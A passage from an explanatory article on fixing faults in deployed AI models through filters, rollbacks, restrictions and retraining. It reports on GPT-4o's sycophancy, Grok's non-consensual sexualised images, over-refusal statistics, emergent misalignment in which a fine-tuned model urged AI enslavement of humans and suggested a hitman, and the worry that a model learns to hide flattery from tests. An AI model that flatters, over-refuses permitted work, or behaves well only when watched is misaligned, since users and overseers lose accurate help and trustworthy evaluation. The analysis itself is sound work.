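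The table compares the designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Computation is relative to the first design.

| Design | Relative computation | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.050% |

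The last design's 0.050% comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic starting on 1 December 2025. Anthropic ran the system in a "shadow deployment", in which a filter records what it would have blocked without affecting users. A developer can do the same with a filter built in a hurry, even if only for an hour.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at roughly 1% and describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The reduction in compute is impressive, but the reduction in refusals is less clear. In the table, the older design refused only 0.073% of requests, so the final design reduced refusals by about a third, and two intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one. Most of the difference between 0.38% and 0.073% presumably comes from other changes, such as different thresholds and a different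 set of forbidden topics.

The same page describes 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the research paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, including correct refusals. For a product with 100 million responses a day, 0.05% would be 50,000 refusals. If 1 in 10,000 responses were bad and the filter caught them all, 10,000 of those refusals would be correct and 40,000 would be mistakes, far fewer than the 500,000 in the earlier example but still most of the refusals.

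These percentages describe ordinary traffic, unlike the 21.9% for the checks in OpenAI's image generator, which came from prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures.

### Filters built under pressure

Determined users can sometimes get around a filter, and the company may then need a new one quickly. Three days after Claude Fable 5's release on 9 June 2026, the US government restricted access to the model because Amazon researchers had reported a way around its filter. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone, trained a stricter classifier for cybersecurity requests, and restored access on 1 July.

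Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It says the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure for this. it-daily's *False Positives* relays developers' reports that the filter reacted to files containing words such as "security", "unsafe" or "hook". "Unsafe" is a keyword in the programming language Rust. If the reports are right, the classifier had partly learned to behave like a blocklist. But they are anecdotal, and code full of such words may also resemble security work in other ways.

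Anthropic had accepted some of these errors in advance. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that it considers probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". For Fable 5 it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. Independent testers noticed the effect before the stricter classifier arrived. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some prompts or passed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the substitution rate was 100%.

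The margin was widest in biology, where Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all queries blocked. It argued that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone else. Staff then spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this reduced biology-related substitutions by about 85% in the company's tests, while the filter still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research, which could serve beneficial or harmful purposes. By Anthropic's later standard, most of the original blocking was therefore unnecessary for safety, but the company took two months to identify which part.

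Cybersecurity probably remained harder to filter accurately. Anthropic doesn't charge programmers for cybersecurity refusals that arrive before any output, but it does charge for such refusals in biology, one of the categories in which it measured few false positives as of September 2026.

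## Rolling back, restricting or switching off a feature

Withdrawal is the crudest quick fix. While it lasted, Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 prevented legitimate use of the model as well as misuse. The main advantage of withdrawal over a new prompt or filter is that the developer doesn't have to invent anything. People have already used the older version, or the product without the feature, so the developer knows roughly what to expect.

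### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update is unusually well documented. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update changed when the model saved memories about users, improved its problem-solving in science and mathematics, and made it more "proactive" in guiding conversations. It also made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too much. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes a screenshot in which a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and GPT-4o called this "incredibly powerful".

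| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored early use and feedback |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | Began the rollback |
| Tuesday 29 April | Finished the rollback for free users, with paying users due to follow that day |

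The prompt change reduced the harm while OpenAI prepared the slower rollback, which took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

### How good changes combined badly

OpenAI attributed the fault to training. In reinforcement learning, several reward signals score a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them, so their feedback probably increased the sycophancy.

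A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the existing signals give a candid answer 0.30 more reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.12. With any one change, the candid answer still leads by 0.18, so a developer who tests each change separately will find nothing wrong. With any two, it leads by 0.06. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.06, and training starts to favour it.

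Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release the combined model measured it. The other evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But this trial shared a weakness with the training, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to win approval was therefore likely to do well.

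A short trial may also have hidden the problem. Kelsey Piper, a writer at Vox whom Nolan quotes, guessed that flattering answers win side-by-side comparisons but annoy people once every answer is flattering. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the numbers were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision.

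### The disputed system prompt

Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, at first gave a different explanation. He wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had since found "an antidote". *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows the differences between the two prompts, which another user had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one included instructions to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

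Willison later added that OpenAI had confirmed the line about the user's vibe wasn't the cause of the flattery, and that other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer. If they were right, GPT-4o already had the same instruction before 24 April, so the line alone can't explain why the model changed that week. It may still have made the new model's flattery worse. OpenAI could check this by running both models with both prompts, but it hasn't reported such a test in its published accounts.

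McLaughlin's mistake is easy to make after a quick fix. An instruction against flattery should reduce flattery whatever the cause, so its success is poor evidence that the previous instruction caused the flattery.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Rolling back a model also brings back the older version's faults. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI released the April update, its chief executive, Sam Altman, already admitted that GPT-4o "glazes too much" (flatters users). He later blamed "the last couple" of updates, but OpenAI withdrew only the latest, so the restored version was probably still somewhat sycophantic. OpenAI described the restored version as "more balanced" and said it was testing further fixes, including changes to its training methods and system prompts.

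After the rollback, a CNN reporter asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god (CNN, 2025). The answer allowed for the idea in a "philosophical or metaphorical sense" but added that no evidence supported it literally. This was more sensible than the answer the self-declared prophet received, but a single question with different wording can't show how much the flattery had declined.

A rollback also removes improvements released with the fault. Altman said the recent updates had "some very good parts", and users lost any gains the April update had made in science, mathematics and memory. OpenAI gave no figures for these gains, so the size of the loss is unknown.

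The loss is smaller when a developer can reverse one change without undoing the others. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of two settings for GPT-5.2 because users preferred faster answers, and accidentally shortened a third, "Extended". On 4 February it restored Extended and kept the intended reductions. It couldn't do the same with GPT-4o because it had combined the changes in one model.

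Restoring an older model doesn't restore the context, c, either. If a user continued a conversation from 26 April, the older model would receive that day's flattering answers in its input. Memories that ChatGPT saved over the weekend could also affect later conversations. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it didn't mention in its accounts whether it removed any memories as part of the rollback.

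After a rollback, people who have adapted to the new version have to adapt again. For GPT-4o this disruption was probably small, because the update had been fully released for only three days when the rollback began. In June 2025, OpenAI also withdrew a version of o4-mini that was meant to improve the length of answers. It did so less than a week after release, because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. If either version had been live for six months, many users would have adjusted their prompts and habits to it, and some would have built their work around it.

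### Bing Chat's shorter conversations

A developer without a good older version can restrict the new one. Microsoft did this in February 2023 with Bing Chat, a chatbot it had just added to its search engine. Microsoft's review of the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that didn't fit its intended tone. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported that Bing sometimes went off topic or was rude.

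On 17 February, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day, according to its *The new Bing & Edge* update of that date. A turn is one question and its reply. After the fifth, the user had to start a new topic with the context cleared. This addressed the problem directly, because the trouble arose when the context c contained a long exchange. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* noted that the limit would also make it harder for users to lead the chatbot past its safeguards step by step.

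Microsoft defended the limit by saying that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The second figure doesn't show how many conversations the limit would cut off, because five turns are ten messages and Microsoft didn't say how many conversations had between 11 and 49. Microsoft had noticed the trouble at 15 questions but set the limit at five.

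Popular Science also reported that Bing would no longer discuss itself, a restriction that Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention. Many users asked for longer chats to be restored, partly so that they could search more effectively. Four days after imposing the limits, Microsoft used its post *The new Bing and Edge* to announce a small increase and promise that ordinary searches would soon stop counting towards the daily chat total.

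Microsoft then repeatedly loosened the limits. The table combines Microsoft's posts with reports by Digital Trends (2023), Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
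| 25 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Within about five weeks, Microsoft was allowing conversations of more than 15 questions, the length at which it had first seen problems. Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi said in March that engineering progress had given the company confidence to expand the limits, so the restriction seems to have worked as a stopgap.

In March the limit per conversation briefly fell by accident from eight turns to six, which Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin called a "regression", according to Neowin. The restriction also didn't prevent false answers, which can come in the first turn. Futurism wrote that these would probably be much harder to fix than the chatbot's strange personality.

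### Fewer AI Overviews

Google restricted a feature based on the question rather than the length of the conversation. In May 2024, it gave everyone in the United States access to AI Overviews, which are language-model summaries shown with the ordinary search results. Users soon found absurd ones. For the search "How many rocks should I eat?", the summary drew on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. Another overview, based on a joke from a discussion forum, suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

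Google said it had made more than a dozen technical changes to *AI Overviews*. Some affected the sources the model receives as context, such as limiting satire and reducing the use of forum posts in answers where they could mislead people. Others affected whether an overview appeared. Google tried to stop overviews for nonsensical questions, added restrictions for kinds of query where overviews had not been very helpful, and tightened its rules on health.

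Google said it looks for patterns instead of correcting queries one by one. This handles similar requests better than blocking the word "rocks", because it can also cover a question about eating gravel. But it risks removing good answers too. During the backlash, Lifehacker tried about two dozen queries, including "how to make banana pudding" and "name the last three U.S. presidents", and saw no overviews, although the feature had answered such questions correctly before. The writer suspected that Google had cut back the feature in response to the criticism, but the check was informal, and Google's post doesn't mention restricting questions like these.

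Even if Google did remove those overviews, users lost little. Someone who wants to make banana pudding can still click on a recipe. Google could restrict the feature broadly because its ordinary search results were a good substitute.

It is unclear how much the restrictions improved accuracy. Google said overviews were about as accurate as its older featured snippets, which display an extract from a web page, but gave no percentage for either. It found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. That figure covers harmful or obscene content, not ordinary mistakes, and counts a question asked by a million people as one query. Google also said that many of the shared screenshots were fake, including some with dangerous advice about smoking during pregnancy, so public examples were a poor guide to the error rate.

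### Grok's image editing in January 2026

The limits that xAI and X placed on Grok's image editing left too much of the feature running. Users had been making sexualised pictures of real women, and of some children, on a large scale. On 14 January 2026, X said it had taken measures to stop "the Grok account" from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. DW reported that this applied to all users. X also blocked users from generating images of real people in bikinis or similar clothing in places where such images were illegal.

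The company also limited image creation and editing to paying subscribers. According to PBS, the stated purpose was to be able to hold people accountable if they abused the Grok account.

X's statement about editing covered only the public @grok bot, not the private chatbot on X, the Grok app or Grok's website. The block on generating images covered Grok within X, but only in certain places, and the statement didn't extend it to the app or website.

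Reporters soon found that editing still worked in these other places. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a test by a reporter at The Verge, who uploaded photos of himself and asked Grok to remove his clothes. Grok did so in the app, in the chatbot on X and on the website, which didn't require an account. All three did this for free, so the restriction to paying subscribers didn't apply everywhere either.

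A larger test is described in Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and one another, and asked it to show the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They invented stories in which the person had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the results:

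| Dates in January 2026 | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful attempts in the first batch, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. An incomplete rollout might explain some of the first batch's results, since testing began on the day of X's announcement, but it is unlikely to explain those from two weeks later.

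Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate in the second batch came from a change to Grok or from chance. If the two sets of prompts were equally difficult and Grok had not changed, a difference this large would appear roughly one time in ten, so it is weak evidence of improvement. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused all the identical or nearly identical prompts the reporters gave them, which suggests such requests weren't especially hard to recognise.

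The public account, however, was no longer producing as many images. This helped because strangers could see what it posted, but it also made the fix look more complete than it was. Ofcom, the British media regulator, welcomed the announcement, and officials in Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok. The European Commission was more cautious and said it would "carefully assess" the changes, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

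Five months later, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reported that dozens of the hundreds of public links its reporters reviewed on Grok's website led to sexualised images or videos, some made without the subject's consent. The pages did not show when users had created the material, so some of it may have predated the restrictions. Blocking new images doesn't remove old ones, and the material was still available. People had recently shared some of the links on X.

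### When withdrawal is the least risky fix

Withdrawal makes most sense when a fault is serious and the developer doesn't yet know its cause. OpenAI had good reasons to roll back GPT-4o, since it had a recent version that people found less objectionable and few users could have come to depend on the new one in a weekend. The fault could also do real damage. Willison told Fortune (2025) that people might make important life decisions based on advice only meant to make them feel good.

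The alternative matters as much as the fault. Let p be the share of responses that are bad, H the harm from a bad response and B the benefit of a good one, both compared with what users would have if the feature were off. If the only choice is to leave the feature on or turn it off, turning it off is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p > B / (B + H).

If the harm of one bad response equals the benefit of 999 good ones, the developer should turn the feature off once more than one response in 1,000 is bad. With AI Overviews, the benefit of a good response was often small because searchers still had the ordinary results, so even a low error rate could justify a restriction. The benefit is larger for people without a comparable tool, and the same error rate may not justify switching the feature off for them. Developers can rarely measure the benefit of a good response or the harm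 of a bad one precisely, but they can at least consider what users would do without the feature.

Withdrawing only the part that fails is often better than either option. Anthropic lost little by deleting one line about length from Claude Code's prompt, whereas Google stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people, and users waited about six months for even a partial return. But a restriction can also be too narrow, as Grok's case shows. If a developer restricts only the public account while the same model remains available through an app and a website, the restriction mainly moves the harm to where fewer people see it.

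Withdrawal does most harm to people who rely on a feature and get no warning. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI acknowledged that many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. An abrupt change in its manner could upset them, even if the earlier manner was bad for them. OpenAI can give notice when it retires a model for ordinary reasons. It announced on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and it later gave users of another model, o3, 90 days' notice. In an emergency there may be no time to warn users. If the complaint is only about style, a developer could still let users keep the withdrawn version for a while, but this would be reckless if the model had been encouraging people to believe they were prophets.

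## Retraining the model, and how it differs from output filtering

After OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, it still had to work on its training methods, because the version it restored was probably somewhat sycophantic too. A rollback can only restore weights that already exist, so if those weights also have the fault, the developer has to train new ones to remove it.

Retraining a model to correct a fault nearly always means more fine-tuning rather than training it again from scratch. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published by AI as Normal Technology, explains that a chatbot gets its abilities from pre-training, which takes months for the largest models and which companies don't repeat for a finished model. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and shapes how the chatbot behaves. It is much cheaper, and companies do it regularly.

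### How training makes an answer less likely

A developer can retrain the model with examples or with rewards. To use examples, staff collect requests like the one that failed and write a good answer to each. Training adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so the bad answers become less probable. To use rewards, the developer has the model write several answers to the same request and scores them. Training makes the answers that score well more probable and the rest less probable.

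Small adjustments add up. Suppose a model uses an offensive phrase in 20% of its answers to a certain question. Those are odds of 1 to 4, and each round of training multiplies them by 0.9. After 30 rounds the odds are 0.25 × 0.9³⁰, and the model uses the phrase about 1% of the time. More rounds would lower the figure further, but never to zero.

The correction also affects requests that weren't in the training data. If one small training step raises the probability of answer y to request x, its effect on answer y′ to another request x′ is approximately

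Δ log P(y′ | x′) ≈ η × g(x′, y′) · g(x, y).

Here η is the step size, and g is a list with one number for each weight. Each number is the rate at which the log-probability of the answer changes as that weight increases. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

A toy model has three weights, and a developer trains it with a step size of 0.01 to refuse a request for a poison gas recipe. The gradient of that refusal's log-probability, which lists how strongly each weight affects it, is (2, 1, 0). If the gradient for refusing a reworded version of the request is (1.5, 1, 0.5), multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 3 + 1 + 0 = 4, so the training step makes this refusal about 4% more probable as well. If the gradient for refusing a question about income tax is (0, 0.1, 2), the sum is 0.1, and that refusal becomes about 0.1% more probable.

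The major advantage of retraining over a blocklist is that it generalizes. Training a model on 500 wordings of a dangerous request will usually correct its responses to thousands of others that nobody wrote down. The same generalization can make the model refuse harmless requests. For example, the model may represent a request for advice on ventilating a garage much as it represents the dangerous one, and then it becomes more likely to refuse both.

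### The goblins

OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins more often because of a training change that had wider effects than intended. The company first clearly noticed the habit in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in a check of verbal tics. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, and the company found the connection to training only after GPT-5.4 had used the words even more.

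The mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt called for playful language. OpenAI found that this personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". A Nerdy response therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblins as any other:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

The system prompt accounted for part of the difference. To look for a cause in training, staff compared the model's answers to the same task with and without creature words. One reward, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets staff audited.

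OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the model also began mentioning goblins more often without the prompt. The company attributes this to a feedback loop. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, and training made such answers more common. OpenAI then reused answers written by the model as examples for fine-tuning, which led later versions to mention goblins in other settings. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

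The evidence for the loop is good but circumstantial. The reward favoured the words, their use spread, and they appeared in the training data. A direct test would retrain the same model without the reward and count how often it mentions goblins, but OpenAI's account doesn't describe such a test.

In mid-March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, which removed the worst-affected answers and reduced mentions of the creatures by GPT-5.4. It did not remove the habit learned in training. GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without it. The lasting fix was to remove the reward and filter examples with creature words out of the training data. That came too late for GPT-5.5, which is why OpenAI added the line to Codex's prompt.

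Filtering the training data has some of the weaknesses of a blocklist. OpenAI noticed that most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so removing every example that mentioned them would have discarded good data. The company published no figures for a model trained after both changes, so outsiders can't yet tell how well the lasting fix worked.

### Refusing too much after safety training

Over-refusal is the best-known side effect of retraining. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that the model learns to associate refusal with all the wording of those requests, including the harmless parts. If many of the harmful examples begin "Write a story in which", the model may become more likely to refuse harmless requests for stories.

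*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) supports this account with measurements of a quantity much like the product of lists in the formula above, taken while models underwent safety training. The value was particularly high between toxic requests and requests that only looked toxic, so training models to refuse the toxic ones also changed how they responded to the others. Models began to over-refuse early in the training. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models still reject harmless queries even when every training example is labelled correctly.

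Some models over-refuse far more than others. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 mostly older models with public weights on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous. They ran the models directly, without any product's filters, so the refusals came from the weights. The table also shows how often each model produced unsafe content in response to toxic requests.

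| Model | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe answers to toxic requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (r = −0.032). Qwen's results show that a model can do well on both, and Airavata's results show that frequent refusals don't guarantee safety. The refusals could also be insulting. When a user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B refused to respond on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory.

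Refusal rates for current commercial models are harder to interpret, because a refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, counted the two kinds of refusal separately in August 2026 and found that models had almost stopped over-refusing on the older test sets for this error.

Filters, rather than safety training, probably explain the high refusal rates in *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments in text. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41.36% of the items, and the stated reason for 672 of its 675 refusals was a restriction on cybersecurity content. Anthropic has improved on Claude Fable 5, which refused 80.21%.

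Over-refusal depends as much on the subject and wording of the requests as on the model. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) put 1,490 requests about laboratory procedures to each of nine models. Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6 refused none of them, while Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1%. Yet in *RefusalBench* (2026), the slightly older Claude Opus 4.7 refused 55 of 60 attempts at biology questions from the harmless tier, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25. Those 60 attempts used only 12 different questions, so these rates could change a lot with another dozen. Any over-refusal rate quoted for a model should therefore come with the name of the test that produced it.

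### Narrow training with broad effects

Refusing a harmless question about poison is close to the behaviour the developer was training, but retraining can also cause errors far from it. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe an example they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which each answer contained a security weakness and no warning about it. In tests, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also said that AIs should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was fed up with their husband to consider a hitman.

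The researchers call this emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

In the control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause it. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model generalises from the apparent intent behind the examples, because an assistant that adds security flaws to a user's program without saying so looks malicious. A developer who writes corrective examples in a hurry could therefore teach the model behaviour that none of them shows.

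Later work has narrowed the finding. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then trained each of 12 open models twice with different random settings. Only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned both times. The original 20% rate is also partly due to the choice of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the original researchers picked the eight questions for their interesting answers, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

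They also found that misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the task. They could look for a safe stopping point in seven of the training runs that produced misalignment. In five, stopping early avoided the problem and kept at least 90% of the new skill. In the other two, it kept 75% and 87%. Betley and colleagues had concluded from a smaller Qwen model that early stopping would not be a simple remedy, so how well it works may depend on the model.

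*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. Its experiments did produce misalignment, but the result was sensitive to trivial features of the data. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but most of that apparent cure came from a difference in answer length and disappeared when the researchers evened out the lengths. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), by contrast, cites studies that found the effect across model families and sizes. Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread at all.

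The experiments are strong evidence that fine-tuning on one subject can change behaviour on unrelated ones, but much weaker evidence about ordinary corrections, because the researchers deliberately chose bad training examples. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a result from Rim and colleagues that is closer to a developer's situation. Even harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in models that use all their weights for every token. The effect is modest, but a company would want to know about it before release.

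### The 2023 dispute about GPT-4

In 2023, people were already arguing publicly about whether updates were making ChatGPT worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing from 52% to 10%. Many users who had been complaining that GPT-4 was getting worse took the study as proof.

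AI as Normal Technology replied that the study had confused a model's behavior with its capability. When the newsletter's writers added 500 composite numbers to the test, they found that the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite". Neither model was really testing whether the numbers were prime. The first version of the study had tested only primes, so this change in the usual guess looked like a severe loss of ability.

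The figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from a revised version of the study that tested 500 primes and 500 composites, so the reply doesn't fully refute them. The March model did better than chance on this balanced test. But the test included composites that are easy to spot, such as 16,450, while the newsletter had left out any number with a factor below 30. The March model may have classified the easy ones correctly and done no better than chance on the rest. It also scored only 59.6% when Chen and colleagues didn't ask it to reason step by step. The June model didn't reason step by step even when asked, and its answers averaged about four characters.

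The programming result is a clearer case of changed behaviour. The June version of GPT-4 had started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running when users fed it straight into other software. When Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 70% of the June programs passed their tests, compared with 52% of the March ones, so the model had become better at these problems.

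The distinction matters for choosing a fix. If the model still has the ability, a new prompt or a few lines of code that strip out the marks may be enough, but only training will bring back an ability it has lost. AI as Normal Technology acknowledges that customers whose product has just broken won't care about the difference.

Average scores can also hide much of the change. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. As many as 8.2% could have gone from right to wrong, while 4% went from wrong to right. GPT-4's willingness to answer changed far more than its accuracy. It gave an opinion on 97.6% of survey questions in March and 22.1% in June. OpenAI may have intended this drop.

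None of this shows which update caused which change, because OpenAI didn't disclose what it had altered between the two versions. The company conceded in a post that month that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse" (quoted in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

### Filtering and retraining on the same failure

To compare retraining with filtering, suppose a company runs a chatbot for new parents and also lets other developers download the model's weights. The chatbot sometimes recommends a little honey for a six-month-old's cough. Honey can cause botulism, a dangerous kind of poisoning, in babies under a year old.

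One fix is a filter that replaces any answer containing "honey" together with "baby", "infant" or "months". The other is fine-tuning the model on 2,000 conversations with correct advice. The company tests both on requests whose old answers it has already judged.

| Requests in the test | With the filter | With the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 400 that produced the dangerous advice | 340 answers blocked | 392 answered correctly |
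| 1,000 about honey or feeding that went well | 60 answers blocked | 15 answers worse |
| 10,000 on other subjects that went well | None blocked | 5 answers worse |

A regression too small to notice in testing can do as much damage as a crude filter, because it applies to nearly all the traffic. Retraining looks better in the first two rows, and the last row shows only five bad answers. Suppose the chatbot gives a million good answers a day and 1% of them concern honey or feeding. The filter then blocks 600 good answers a day. The retrained model spoils 150 answers about honey and feeding and about 495 on other subjects, or about 645 in total.

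The next table compares the two fixes more generally.

| | Output filter | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The check on finished answers, F | The weights, θ |
| Time | Hours for a word rule, weeks for a classifier | Weeks to months |
| Cost | Little for a word rule; a classifier adds computing to every answer | Examples, computing and a full round of tests, but nothing extra per answer |
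| Undoing it | Delete the rule | Restore the old weights, and the old fault |
| Reach across the company's products | Only products that use the filter | Every product that adopts the new weights |
| Downloaded weights | No effect | Helps only people who download the new version |
| What the parent receives | An apology | Usually the right advice |
| Typical error | Blocks good answers that resemble bad ones | Changes answers to other requests |
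| Tendency inside the model | Unchanged | Weaker, but possibly still there |
| Ease of testing | Run the rule over stored answers | Generate and judge new answers on every subject |

Publishing a model's weights can decide whether a company should filter its output or retrain it. Downloaded copies run without the company's filter, so parents who use another firm's app built on a downloaded copy still get the advice about honey. Retraining helps those parents only if the other firm switches to the new version, because the company can't recall the old one.

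The filter's biggest advantage is that the company can test it on stored answers. To test the retrained model, someone has to generate new answers and judge whether each is worse than the old one. Because the model's answers vary from one attempt to the next even without retraining, five worse answers in 10,000 could easily be chance, and the company would need a far larger test to find out. It also has to guess which subjects to include, and few people correcting advice about honey would think to check answers about car seats.

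The hardest thing to establish after retraining is whether the tendency is gone. Retraining lowers the probability of the bad answer on the requests that the company tests, but the model may still give the old answer to others. Research on repairing emergent misalignment gives some reason for worry. In one method, inoculation prompting, developers add to the training examples an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to learn to misbehave unprompted. Schreiber and Goldstein report that this cut misaligned answers by GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, but that targeted prompts could bring much of the behaviour back. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that, in one experiment, three repairs reduced misalignment, but some of it then appeared only in particular contexts, including entirely harmless prompts.

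Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made a similar point about flattery to Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. He said that training a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". Sycophancy would then appear less often in tests and be harder to detect in use. Output filtering avoids this problem because developers who install a filter don't assume that the model itself has changed.

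### Whether prompts and filters are enough

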